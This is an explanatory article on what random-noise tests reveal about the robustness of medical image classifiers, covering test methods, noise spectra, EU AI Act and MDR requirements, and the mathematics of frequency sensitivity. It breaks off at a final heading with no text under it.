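# What random-noise tests do and do not reveal about medical image classifiers

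## How a noise test of a medical image classifier works

A noise test is a robustness check for image-analysis software. A tester adds random noise to a set of test images, runs the software on them again, and measures how much its performance or its answers change. The test is easy to run because it requires no new patients and no knowledge of how the software works inside, and many papers on artificial intelligence in radiology and pathology include one. The most common form uses white noise, which has the same average power at every spatial frequency, from broad shading to the finest texture. It is unclear how much a good score shows about robustness, because medical image classifiers do not respond equally to all of these frequencies and the noise in real scans is not spread evenly across them.

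Noise testing comes from general computer vision. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C from ordinary photographs by adding noise, blur and other faults at graded strengths. It exposed large weaknesses in the best classifiers of the time. Medical imaging adopted this kind of stress test more slowly, according to *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026).

### What the classifier puts out

A digital medical image is a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel (three in a colour image). A medical image classifier takes this grid and outputs a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", or nine types of bowel tissue. A cut-off called the threshold turns the score into an answer.

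A detector also locates the lesion, usually with a box around it. A measuring tool returns a quantity, such as the volume of a tumour, often after tracing the tumour's outline (segmentation). These outputs need different metrics, and noise can affect them very differently. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained three classifiers, three segmentation networks and three detectors on the same 8,617 breast ultrasound images in *Noise-robustness test for ultrasound breast nodule neural network models as medical devices*. The performance of one detector, Faster R-CNN, fell almost to zero after a little noise, while that of the DenseNet classifier stayed fairly steady. Not all detectors are this fragile. The one in *A synergistic framework integrating global context and structural features* lost at most 1.47% of its precision score under noise and blur, with the largest loss under blur.

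The usual measure of a classifier's performance is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold for classifying a patient as diseased. If noise raises every patient's score by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, but some healthy patients can now score above the hospital's fixed threshold and be classified as diseased.

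In *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, Islam, Li and Glocker (2023) altered the brightness, contrast, gamma, sharpness and blur of chest X-rays. In most cases the AUC changed little, but the true and false positive rates shifted. They did not add random noise, but noise can have the same effect, so a noise test that reports only AUC can miss many changed answers.

### The test, step by step

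The tester first chooses a noise strength, usually the standard deviation σ of the random values. ALGhafri and Lim (2026), in *Transfer learning with Bayesian optimization for colorectal cancer histopathology classification*, scaled their tissue images to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and set σ to 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. A σ of 0.05 is about 13 of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) instead uses strengths of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 times the standard deviation of brain intensities in each MRI channel, so the same number means much weaker noise if those intensities span only a small part of the scale. Because units differ between papers, σ values are hard to compare without checking the units first.

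The tester then draws a random value for each pixel, with an average of zero and independent of the values at all other pixels, and adds it to that pixel. ALGhafri and Lim clipped the result, setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Clipping is common, but it means a black pixel can only get lighter and a white one only darker. At σ = 0.20 a black pixel rises by 0.08 on average, so the test lowers contrast as well as adding grain. *Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation* (Jiu, Nijjer and colleagues, 2025) used noise up to σ = 1.0. Clipping at that level turns about 62% of mid-grey pixels fully black or fully white.

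The tester runs the unchanged model on the noisy copies and compares. One option is to recompute accuracy or AUC over the whole test set. The other is to count answers image by image, and Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, give the formal version of that count:

R(x, γ) = the probability that f(x + δ) = y, for a random δ of size at most γ

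Here x is the image, δ the perturbation, γ the limit on its size, f the classifier's answer and y the correct label. If the classifier is right on 93 of 100 noisy copies, the estimate of R is 0.93, give or take about 0.05. The formula counts correct answers. A count of changed answers uses the classifier's answer on the clean image in place of y, so the two counts differ on images that the classifier got wrong before noise was added.

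Testers choose how many noisy copies of each image to draw, and the number varies widely. The BraTS-GoAT study applied one fixed draw to every case, while *Self-Supervised Stacked Masked Denoising Autoencoder (S2MDAE) for Brain MRI Denoising* used five draws per noise strength. A few draws per image are enough to estimate an average over thousands of images, but they are unreliable for detecting rare failures on any one image. Even 100 draws without an error are consistent with a true error rate of about 3% on that image.

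Repeating the test at higher noise strengths gives a curve. In ALGhafri and Lim's test, accuracy stayed fairly stable up to σ = 0.15 and then declined. For the mammogram model in *Quantum-SpinalNet*, sensitivity (the share of cancers that the model flags) fell from 94.1% on clean images to 92.8% at σ = 0.05 and 90.9% at σ = 0.10. At σ = 0.10, the model therefore missed 32 more cancers in every thousand than it did on clean images. Two models' curves can cross, so a claim that one is more robust than the other is incomplete without the noise strength. The S2MDAE study compared a brain MRI model trained with noise to a version trained without it. At σ = 0.05, the noise-trained model kept 72.93% of its clean accuracy and the other kept 63.74%. At σ = 0.10, the version trained without noise kept more, even though this was the strength used in the other model's training.

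The last step is to decide what counts as passing, and this is where published tests are least rigorous. *Machine learning vs. radiomics for discriminating atypical cartilaginous tumors from benign enchondromas* added noise at 5% of the intensity range together with small rotations, found no significant difference in AUC (p = 0.90), and took this as proof of robustness. A high p-value means only that the comparison found no difference, and a small test set will often fail to find one that exists. A proper test would fix the largest acceptable loss beforehand and compare it with the confidence interval. *Federated learning with swarm intelligence for efficient and secure medical image analysis* makes a broader claim, describing the accuracy retained after 3% of pixels were randomly turned black or white as "practical robustness for real-world clinical deployment".

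### Spatial frequency and the colour of noise

Take a chest X-ray 1,024 pixels wide. The lungs are two broad dark fields on either side of the bright heart and spine, so from left to right the brightness rises and falls only once or twice. That is a low spatial frequency, one or two cycles per image width. An old infection may have left a speck of calcium in one lung, two or three pixels across. To draw its sharp edges takes waves of hundreds of cycles per image width. The limit for this image is 512 cycles, at which neighbouring pixels alternate between light and dark. (Similar specks in a mammogram, called microcalcifications, can be an early sign of cancer.)

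The Fourier transform splits an image into such waves. For each frequency and direction, it gives the wave's strength and the position of its crests, and adding all the waves together rebuilds the image exactly. The power at a frequency is the square of the wave's strength. Lung shading has nearly all its power in the lowest few frequencies. The calcium speck has little total power, spread over a wide range of frequencies that includes the highest, where lung shading has almost none.

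Independent pixel noise has the same average power at all of them, and the reason is short. The strength of any one wave in the noise is a weighted sum of the noise values, and its power is the square of that sum. Squaring produces two kinds of term: each pixel's value times itself, and products of values from two different pixels. The products average to zero because the pixels are independent and each value has an average of zero. What remains is the variance σ², and the frequency has dropped out. With N(k) for the strength of wave k, scaled by the square root of the number of pixels:

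average of |N(k)|² = σ², for every k

This argument does not depend on the shape of the distribution. Gaussian values with σ = 0.10 and values drawn evenly between −0.173 and +0.173 have the same variance, so both give white noise of the same power. In the literature, "uniform noise" normally describes how the tester drew the pixel values, and does not mean that the noise is whiter than Gaussian noise. The spectrum is flat only on average. In a single draw, the power varies from one frequency to the next, and averaging over many draws smooths out this variation.

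Even photon noise can be white in this sense. Jiu and colleagues simulated two kinds of noise in chest X-rays. Gaussian noise, which represented noise from the detector's electronics, was equally strong everywhere. Poisson noise, which represented the random arrival of X-ray photons, was stronger in bright areas. Both were independent from pixel to pixel, so both had flat average spectra before clipping, but their effects differed sharply. When the task was to tell pneumothorax (air outside the lung) from atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), the strongest Poisson noise lowered the AUC from 0.737 to 0.382, while the strongest Gaussian noise lowered it by only 0.123. When the task was to tell effusion from oedema, Gaussian noise did more harm, lowering the AUC by 0.462.

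Jiu and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on high-frequency edges for one task and low-frequency texture for the other. The noise spectra cannot explain the contrast, since they have the same shape. The dependence of photon noise on brightness, or the heavy clipping of the Gaussian noise, seems a more likely explanation. An AUC far below 0.5 is also odd, because it means that the model ranks the cases backwards, whereas losing information alone would leave it near chance.

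Coloured noise has more power at some frequencies than at others. A simple way to make it is to replace each value in white noise with the average of itself and its neighbours. This largely cancels the fine waves but keeps the coarse ones, so the grain clumps into blotches. The tester can then scale the result back up to the original σ. Each pixel now changes by as much on average as before, and a histogram of the Gaussian values looks the same, but the power is concentrated at low frequencies. Noise in finished medical images is often coloured, because image formation mixes the signals of neighbouring pixels. Jiu and colleagues note that a more faithful version of their simulation could include spatially correlated noise, among other things.

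### What a pass is supposed to predict

*Strategies to Improve the Robustness and Generalizability of Deep Learning Segmentation* (Tran, Zeevi and Payabvash, 2025) distinguishes robustness, which is stable performance under varying imaging conditions, from generalisability, which is good performance on entirely new data. It lists noise among the things that vary between hospitals, along with scanner make, acquisition protocol, patient position and image artefacts. The practical question is then when passing a white-noise test implies that a classifier is safe under the image changes it will meet in a hospital.

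To check whether a noise test is informative, an evaluator sets a noise strength and a pass mark, lists the changes the hospital expects, and measures the same models under the noise and under those changes. The test is informative if models that pass it stay accurate under the listed changes more often than models that fail it.

ALGhafri and Lim's tables allow a rough comparison between noise robustness and accuracy at a new hospital. They trained eight networks on one public set of tissue images, scored each for robustness to Gaussian noise, and then ran all eight on slides from a hospital in Oman. DenseNet201 had classified every test image from the public set correctly and scored 0.988 under noise. On the Omani slides its accuracy was 52.46%, where a program that always answered "mucosa" would have reached about 40%. This is a missed weakness, because the model passed the noise test but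 failed under a change that occurs in real hospital use. None of the eight networks exceeded 60% accuracy on the Omani slides. The noise scores did partly match the models' ranking in Oman. The two MobileNet variants had the lowest noise scores and the lowest accuracy there, and the rank correlation across all eight networks was about 0.55. With only eight models, that correlation could be due to chance.

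A noise test can also overstate a model's weakness, if the model fails only under noise that no patient's image will contain. In Jiu and colleagues' test, performance on pneumothorax collapsed at 10 photons per pixel. They report that conventional radiography works with 1,000 to 10,000, and they describe their highest noise levels as stress tests. A buyer who rejected the model on that result alone would be judging it by conditions outside normal use, when its performance at 1,000 photons per pixel matters far more.

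A noise-test result from one scanner also may not hold for another, because the test adds noise to images that already differ between machines in resolution, texture and noise. MobileNetV2 scored 0.944 under noise on the Omani images and 0.622 on a second public set, whose images ALGhafri and Lim had enlarged from 150 to 224 pixels across. They retrained and retuned the network for each set, so the images alone do not explain the gap. But the gap is wide enough that a noise score from one hospital's images needs checking on another's before anyone relies on it there.

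## What regulators and standards ask for

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to be robust but does not prescribe any robustness test. It leaves such detail to technical standards, and the European standards on robustness are late. Adding random noise to test images is common practice, but the Act does not require it. The same cannot be assumed in other markets, because device regulators in the United States, China and South Korea issue their own guidance. Professional bodies add more, such as the 2026 practice parameter from the American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine.

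### Article 15 of the AI Act

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle (paragraph 1). They must also be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", and backup plans are one way to achieve this (paragraph 4). Neither paragraph specifies the type or strength of disturbance, the metric or the pass mark. Under paragraph 2, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

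Paragraph 3 requires makers to declare a system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use, but it doesn't require the same for robustness. A hospital can therefore expect the manual to state a classifier's accuracy, but the maker does not have to include how far that accuracy falls on noisy images.

The Act does not define robustness, so where noise belongs is a matter of interpretation. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) compared the legal terms with those of machine learning research. They match legal "robustness" with stable performance under noise or unplanned changes in the data, such as those caused by a hospital upgrading its X-ray machine. Disturbances designed by an attacker to fool the model fall mostly under cybersecurity, in paragraph 5. On this reading, a noise test is relevant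 evidence for the robustness requirement in paragraph 4 but has little bearing on paragraph 5.

Nolte and colleagues also point out that the Act regulates whole AI systems, while researchers mostly study models. A product might remove noise from each image before classifying it, or reject images of poor quality. Testing the model alone would then understate how well the product handles noise. It could also overstate this, for example if the product sharpens its input and amplifies the noise.

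Guides to compliance are only a little more specific than the law. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's duties into a list of checks. Those for robustness and safety are stress testing with extreme loads or edge cases, monitoring for data drift, deliberate fault injection, backup components, simulated attacks, handover to a human after a failure, and a check that the model's confidence matches its performance. The list does not name noise tests, though one could count as stress testing. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a yes/no checklist from a German research institute, includes reports of robustness tests under "difficult or imperfect conditions". White noise fits that description, as do blurred images or scans from an old machine.

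### When the duties reach medical devices

The AI Act applies to medical devices alongside the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR). Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) sets out two conditions for an AI medical tool to be high-risk. The tool must be a medical device or a safety component of one, and the MDR must require a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products, to assess the device. Many image classifiers meet both conditions. According to AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi*, the MDR currently places software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, and only makers of class I products can certify them without a notified body.

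The high-risk duties will bind these devices from 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, the previous date for medical devices was 2 August 2027, one year earlier. The other date in the Omnibus, 2 December 2027, applies to the uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as education, employment and law enforcement, whereas devices come under the product laws in Annex I. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from a Slovenian regulator, gives the same two dates.

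Device makers had hoped for more than a delay, but the final compromise kept devices under the AI Act's high-risk requirements. It does allow the Commission to limit individual duties under the Act where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027, according to the data and digital part of Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*. If those cases include robustness, makers of medical classifiers will have to look to device law for part of what Article 15 now covers.

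The Commission proposed amendments to the MDR on 16 December 2025, according to the medtech part of Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*. The proposal does not move the August 2028 date, but it could reduce the number of products the date affects. AboutPharma describes a new classification rule under which software that guides care in non-serious situations would drop to class I. No notified body would assess that software, so it would no longer meet the AI Act's conditions for a high-risk device. Software for serious or critical situations, presumably including classifiers that look for cancer, would stay in the higher classes.

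On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on the revision. The committee wants to remove AI requirements that duplicate those of the MDR and asks the Commission for rules tailored to AI devices, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. This position is not law, so makers still have to plan for August 2028.

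### The technical standards

Makers can choose to follow a harmonised standard, a European standard that the Commission has accepted for showing compliance with the AI Act. Authorities then presume that the product complies. If such a standard prescribed a noise test, most makers would probably run it. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the existing and planned standards on robustness and found them too general to guide a maker's choice of test.

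ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a technical report on neural networks, was the only international robustness standard that European bodies had adopted by then. According to Tamponi and colleagues, it defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which no finite set of tests could demonstrate. It then surveys ways to assess robustness. Statistical methods measure how far performance drops from an undisturbed reference set. Formal methods prove mathematically that a property holds, but require restrictive assumptions. Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement.

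A noise test is a statistical method in this scheme. The overview also lists metrics, including accuracy, recall, specificity and AUC, but the maker of a mammogram classifier cannot tell from the list which metric must stay stable, under what disturbance or within what margin.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods, and Europe had not adopted it when Tamponi and colleagues wrote. A formal method might prove that, for a given image, no change smaller than a set size can alter the classifier's answer. A noise test samples some of those changes at random, so it can miss a harmful one. A proof is stronger evidence where it is available, but it covers only the images and the range of changes it assumes. A planned third part, ISO/IEC 24029-3, should deal with attacks and with shifts in the data.

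JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for the AI Act's harmonised standards. Its original deadline was 30 April 2025, and in late 2025 Tamponi and colleagues expected the work to finish by early 2026. In July 2026 the Omnibus still cited delays to the standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The Commission first proposed a conditional trigger for those duties, but the final text sets fixed dates, as Taylor Wessing explains. The robustness duty will therefore apply to device makers from August 2028 even if the standard is not ready.

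### What developers test when nobody prescribes a test

Developers have no set test to follow, so they choose their own or, in many cases, run none. In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) looked at more than 50 biomedical foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks.

| Evidence of robustness | Share of models |
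|---|---|
| None | 31.4% |
| Consistent performance on several datasets | 33.3% |
| Data from external sites | 9.8% |
| Shifted data | 5.9% |
| Synthetic data | 3.9% |

The percentages are consistent with a total of 51 models, which would mean that only three had a test on shifted data and two had a test on synthetic data. Some models had more than one kind of test, so the shares can overlap.

The most common evidence, consistent performance on several datasets, is weaker than it looks. Xian and colleagues object that the relationship between the datasets is generally unknown. Two sets of chest X-rays might come from different hospitals that use the same scanner and settings, in which case good results on both would reveal little about how the model performs at a hospital with a different scanner. Testing at external sites can be more effective, but fewer than one model in ten was tested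 that way.

These figures show how little robustness testing of any kind developers report. They don't count noise tests specifically, and the survey also includes language models, for which pixel noise makes no sense, so we can't tell from it how common noise tests are among image classifiers. A test that is easy to run would at least be an improvement for the 31.4% with none.

### A test for each use, or one test for all

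Tamponi and colleagues argue that testers must specify how a system will be used before they can specify a robustness test for it. They start from the common idea that a model is robust if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. Testers then have to decide which changes count as small and which output has to stay stable. Both decisions depend on what the system is for, so a system that is robust in one setting can be fragile in another.

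They divide the problem into "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The first is the aspect of performance that must hold, and it depends on which errors do the most harm. A shop may accept more false alarms to miss fewer thieves. A video filter for children should block all harmful videos, even if it also blocks some good ones. The second is the disturbances that the system will encounter. For a classifier of CT scans, these can include a different scanner model, a larger patient or a lower radiation dose. The training data and network design also influence which disturbances cause trouble.

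Their main example compares two published studies of medical image classifiers. One classifier detected kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its developers tested it against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. The other detected signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on images from Shenzhen, China, and tested it on images from the United States. Both studies compared AUC before and after the disturbance, but their robustness results have almost nothing in common. Neither study used random noise.

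The example Tamponi and colleagues use shows that two research groups tested different things, but it doesn't show, as they intend, that the two classifiers needed different tests. Both classifiers might have benefited from both tests, since a tissue classifier also has to cope with slides from other hospitals and an attacker could alter a chest X-ray. The argument is stronger when applied to the details of a test. Even if every classifier were tested for scanner changes, the relevant changes and the acceptable loss of performance would differ between a CT classifier and a tissue classifier.

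Xian and colleagues reach a similar position from the testing side. They contrast tests that bound the size of a disturbance with tests that start from faults likely to occur in use. For a brain MRI model, a size-based test allows any altered image x′ that satisfies

‖x′ − x‖₂ < ε

where x is the original image, ε is the limit, and the left-hand side is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. Many images inside this limit look like nothing a scanner would produce, and some common scanner faults are too large to fit inside it. A test based on likely faults would apply the artefacts and distortions that MRI departments do see. A white-noise test usually belongs with the size-based tests, since the tester chooses a strength and not a fault.

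Xian and colleagues propose listing the situations a model has to handle for each task. Their example for software that drafts MRI reports includes images from the four largest scanner vendors, variation in contrast and resolution, and common artefacts. The software would be allowed to refuse an image of very poor quality. Tamponi and colleagues propose something similar for European standards. General standards would set shared terms and principles, standards for each field would list the disturbances that matter there, and a public repository of methods would help keep the system up to date.

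There is a reasonable case for one simple test instead. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, wants a small number of general requirements for all sectors, with special rules only where strictly necessary. Tamponi and colleagues, who report this position, doubt that general rules can be clear enough to apply, but they accept that general standards are more efficient to develop and maintain. A fixed test is also easy to repeat and lets buyers compare products from different vendors. A noise test requires no knowledge of the network's design, as Jiang and colleagues point out, so a vendor can submit to it without revealing that design.

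A fixed test also makes it harder for makers to choose favourable conditions. A maker that writes its own list of relevant disturbances can leave out those its product fails. Detailed standards for each field could prevent this, but they do not exist yet, and a common noise test would be available much sooner.

A noise test is therefore a sensible minimum, as long as nobody treats it as proof of the "appropriate" robustness that Article 15 requires. Testers must still choose the noise strength, the metric and the largest acceptable loss, and these choices depend on how the classifier will be used. For example, an amount of noise that is ordinary in low-dose CT could be far beyond anything in a normal chest X-ray. A standard could specify these choices for each type of image, but it would then no longer be a single test for all of them.

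### A noise test for breast ultrasound devices

Jiang and colleagues' breast ultrasound study is an example of a vendor-neutral noise test, but it is now mainly of historical interest. It appeared in June 2023, a year before the EU adopted the AI Act. Although its title refers to medical devices, it tested publicly available network designs, not products on sale.

The training images came from a hospital in Ningbo, China. The test images came from a separate public collection and showed 487 benign and 210 malignant cases. Even the scores on clean images therefore reflect a change of data source as well as the difficulty of the task. Jiang and colleagues scaled the images to run from 0 to 1 and raised the noise level in steps of 0.02. They used three types of noise:

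- Salt-and-pepper noise turned a share of the pixels fully black or fully white, in equal numbers. The level was the share of pixels replaced.
- For Gaussian noise, the level was the standard deviation.
- Speckle noise, a grainy pattern typical of ultrasound, multiplied the image by random values from a gamma distribution. The level was again the standard deviation.

They trained each network once on clean images and once on a set in which 60% of the images contained noise, and averaged the results over 100 runs. Overall, accuracy fell by about 5% to 40%. Among the classifiers trained on clean images, ResNet did worst under salt-and-pepper and Gaussian noise. Its accuracy fell by about 40% and its recall (sensitivity) by about 75%, so reporting only accuracy would have hidden much of the damage.

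The same problem affected one of the lesion detectors, YOLOv3. At noise levels above 0.2 it missed most of the lesions, but its precision stayed high because the boxes it drew were correct, so it would have passed a test that set a minimum for precision alone.

Speckle had little effect on most networks, including ResNet and DenseNet, but EfficientNet, the third classifier, lost about 25% of its recall. These results are less reassuring for ultrasound, where speckle is the typical noise, than they look, because the same noise level disturbs an image by different amounts depending on the type of noise. For a dark grey pixel with a brightness of 0.2 and a noise level of 0.10, Gaussian noise causes a root-mean-square change of 0.10. Speckle that multiplies the pixel by a random factor with a standard deviation of 0.10 causes a change of only 0.02. Salt-and-pepper noise leaves nine in ten such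 pixels unchanged but alters the tenth so much that the root-mean-square change across all ten is about 0.18.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that speckle did less harm because it multiplies the brightness instead of adding to it, and this arithmetic supports them. Their speckle disturbed the dark parts of an image much less than the other noise did. The result does not show that the networks would cope with speckle of the same total size as the other noise.

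Jiang and colleagues also did not set a level of performance that a device should keep, although they ranked the networks. To check that their results were not due to chance, they repeated the experiment with versions of each network saved at three other points in training. They found no significant differences from the first results, which is some evidence that the results are repeatable.

After training on noisy images, ResNet went from being the worst classifier under Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise to the most accurate and most robust of the three. The segmentation networks also kept nearly all their accuracy as the noise increased. The detectors did not improve, and YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 did worse than the versions trained on clean images. If a regulator published a fixed noise test, makers could train their classifiers on the same noise. A buyer who sees a good score would need to ask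 whether the maker had done this.

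## Why white noise measures an average over frequencies

White noise disturbs every spatial frequency equally, so a white-noise test measures a classifier's average sensitivity over all frequencies, but not how that sensitivity is distributed among them. A classifier that responds slightly to every frequency can get the same score as one that responds almost entirely to one narrow band, yet the two will behave very differently if a scanner's noise is strong in that band. A short calculation shows why the test measures an average. It is exact for a linear classifier and approximate for a neural network under weak noise.

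### The variance of the score

Take a classifier with two answers, "disease" and "no disease". Let s(x) be its raw score for disease minus its raw score for no disease on image x, so that the answer is "disease" when s(x) is above zero. The gradient g is a list of d numbers, one per pixel, and each number is the rate at which s rises as that pixel gets brighter. Weak noise n changes the score by the dot product of the two:

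s(x + n) − s(x) ≈ g·n = g₁n₁ + g₂n₂ + … + g_d n_d

This change is zero on average, because each noise value is. Its variance is the average of its square. As in the calculation of white noise's flat spectrum, the products of values from different pixels average to zero, which leaves:

variance of the score = σ²(g₁² + g₂² + … + g_d²) = σ²‖g‖²

Only the sum of the squares is left, and the arrangement of the gradient over the image has dropped out.

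The same sum can be taken over frequencies. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, prove that the Fourier transform of the gradient, scaled to keep total power the same, is the gradient of the score with respect to the waves that make up the image. Call it G(k). Its squared size |G(k)|² is the square of the classifier's frequency sensitivity at wave k. If noise has the power spectrum S(k) and the same statistics everywhere in the image, its waves are uncorrelated, and each adds its own share to the variance:

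white noise: variance = σ² × the sum of |G(k)|² over all k

coloured noise: variance = the sum of S(k)|G(k)|² over all k

White noise has the same power, S(k) = σ², at every frequency k, so σ² moves outside the sum. The result is the average squared sensitivity across frequencies multiplied by the constant dσ². For coloured noise, the sum weights the squared sensitivity at each frequency by the noise power there.

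The average gives every wave equal weight, and a two-dimensional image has far more fine waves than coarse ones. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the frequency limit along each axis is 112 cycles per image width. Waves below a quarter of that limit, 28 cycles, make up only about 5% of the total, so white noise has only about 5% of its energy in the range that contains the broad shading and most of the visible outline of the anatomy.

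Photon noise is stronger in bright areas, so it doesn't have the same statistics everywhere, and its power spectrum alone is not enough. The general formula uses the covariance matrix C, whose entry for pixels i and j is the average product of the noise at those two pixels:

variance of the score = gᵀCg

### From variance to changed answers

The answer changes when noise pushes the score across zero. The distance from s(x) to zero is the margin, m. If the change in score follows a normal distribution with standard deviation D, then

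share of changed answers ≈ Φ(−m/D)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, derive this formula for white noise, where D = σ‖g‖, and extend it to several classes and to coloured noise. The pixel noise need not be Gaussian. The dot product adds up thousands of independent contributions, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution unless a handful of pixels dominate the gradient.

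The formula is also much faster than counting. On small image sets, Han and colleagues needed about 10,000 noisy copies per image for the counted share to stabilize. For 50 images and one standard network, counting took 20 minutes on a graphics processor, while the formula took two seconds. They also found that the network's confidence score was a poor estimate of its robustness to noise, which makes sense because an image with a large margin can still be fragile if the gradient there is steep.

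Suppose now that 2% of the frequencies hold 80% of the squared gradient. In a 224 by 224 image, the waves below about 18 cycles per image width would make up such a 2%. These figures are invented for the arithmetic. A tester compares white noise with noise of the same total energy, all of it spread evenly over the sensitive 2%. The power there is 1/0.02 = 50 times that of the white noise, and it acts on 80% of the squared gradient:

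variance = 50σ² × 0.8‖g‖² = 40σ²‖g‖²

The variance under the concentrated noise is 40 times as large as under white noise, so the standard deviation is √40 ≈ 6.3 times as large. For images whose margin is 3 white-noise standard deviations, white noise changes Φ(−3) ≈ 0.13% of the classifier's answers, while the concentrated noise changes Φ(−3/6.3), or about 32%.

White noise can also overstate the danger. If a scanner's noise puts the same energy into only the other 98% of the frequencies, the variance is 0.2/0.98, about a fifth of its white-noise value. With the same margin, fewer than one answer in ten billion would change. A buyer who rejected the classifier because of its 0.13% error rate under white noise would be rejecting it for errors that this scanner's noise almost never causes.

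| Margin, in white-noise standard deviations | Answers changed by white noise | By equal energy in the sensitive 2% | By equal energy in the other 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 44% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 32% | almost none |
| 10 | almost none | 5.7% | almost none |
| 20 | almost none | 0.08% | almost none |

The row for a margin of 10 is the most worrying for a tester. White noise would never change the classifier's answer on such an image, however many noisy copies the tester drew, but the concentrated noise changes one answer in 18.

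The colour of the noise matters only if the classifier is more sensitive to some frequencies than to others. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, prove that the noise a classifier tolerates, relative to its distance from an error, depends on the same sum of noise power weighted by squared gradient. If the gradient points in a typical random direction, it is spread roughly equally across frequencies, and the sum is the same for nearly any noise spectrum. A white-noise result would then hold for coloured noise too.

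They tested a related prediction on VGG-19, a network for ordinary photographs, by adding noise only to nearly white pixels. Across 30,000 images, the amount of noise the network tolerated was mostly within a factor of two of the prediction. It tolerated more than predicted on images with many white pixels, possibly because white pixels are often background. This test varied the location of the noise, not its frequency. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that photograph classifiers are consistently more sensitive to some frequencies than to others, and that the pattern depends on the training data, training method and network design. The assumption of a random direction is therefore doubtful in general, but how far it fails has to be measured for each model.

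### The same result from Fisher information

Hospitals see a classifier's probabilities rather than its raw score. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (Sengupta and Anastasio, 2026) measures how those probabilities respond to a small change in the image. It uses a d by d matrix F, the input-dependent Fisher information. Each class contributes a matrix, the gradient of its log-probability times that gradient's transpose, and F is the average of these matrices weighted by the class probabilities. A small perturbation δ changes the predicted probabilities by about ½δᵀFδ, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

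For random noise, the average of δᵢδⱼ is the entry Cᵢⱼ of the covariance matrix, so averaging over the noise gives:

expected change ≈ ½ trace(FC)

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. For white noise it reduces to σ² times the trace of F, and the trace of F equals the sum of F's eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the sensitivity in one direction of image space, so the sum again combines the sensitivities in all directions.

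With two classes of probability p₁ and p₂, the matrix has a simple form:

F = p₁p₂ggᵀ

With two classes, the matrix has rank one, so g is the only direction that matters for weak perturbations. The expected change is then ½p₁p₂gᵀCg, which is the score variance multiplied by ½p₁p₂. The expected change therefore shows the same 40-fold increase as in the example, as long as the noise is weak enough for the approximation to hold. In general, the rank is at most one less than the number of classes. A classifier of nine tissue types has at most eight sensitive directions at any one image, out of 150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, so nearly all the energy of white noise lies outside the sensitive directions.

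The factor p₁p₂ is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. A low Fisher value can therefore mean the classifier is very confident, even if its raw score is quite sensitive. The Fisher value measures how much the confidence changes and does not replace a count of changed answers.

Sengupta and Anastasio tested whether F identifies the parts of an image that matter. They trained two networks on retinal scans, chest X-rays and simulated brain MRI, then replaced 1% to 3% of the pixels with Gaussian noise, choosing either the pixels the method ranked most sensitive or those it ranked least sensitive. Performance differed more between these two sets of pixels than it did when any of six common heatmap methods ranked them. Noise of similar strength can therefore harm performance much more in some parts of an image than in others.

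The two networks also differed in where they were sensitive. Both detected enlarged hearts on chest X-rays with similar precision and recall, between 0.77 and 0.80. In the examples shown, one was sensitive mainly near the borders of the heart, while the other's sensitivity was more spread out. These results concern location and apply only to inputs close to the images tested, but they are direct evidence that medical classifiers with similar accuracy can have different sensitivities.

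### How far random noise is from the worst case

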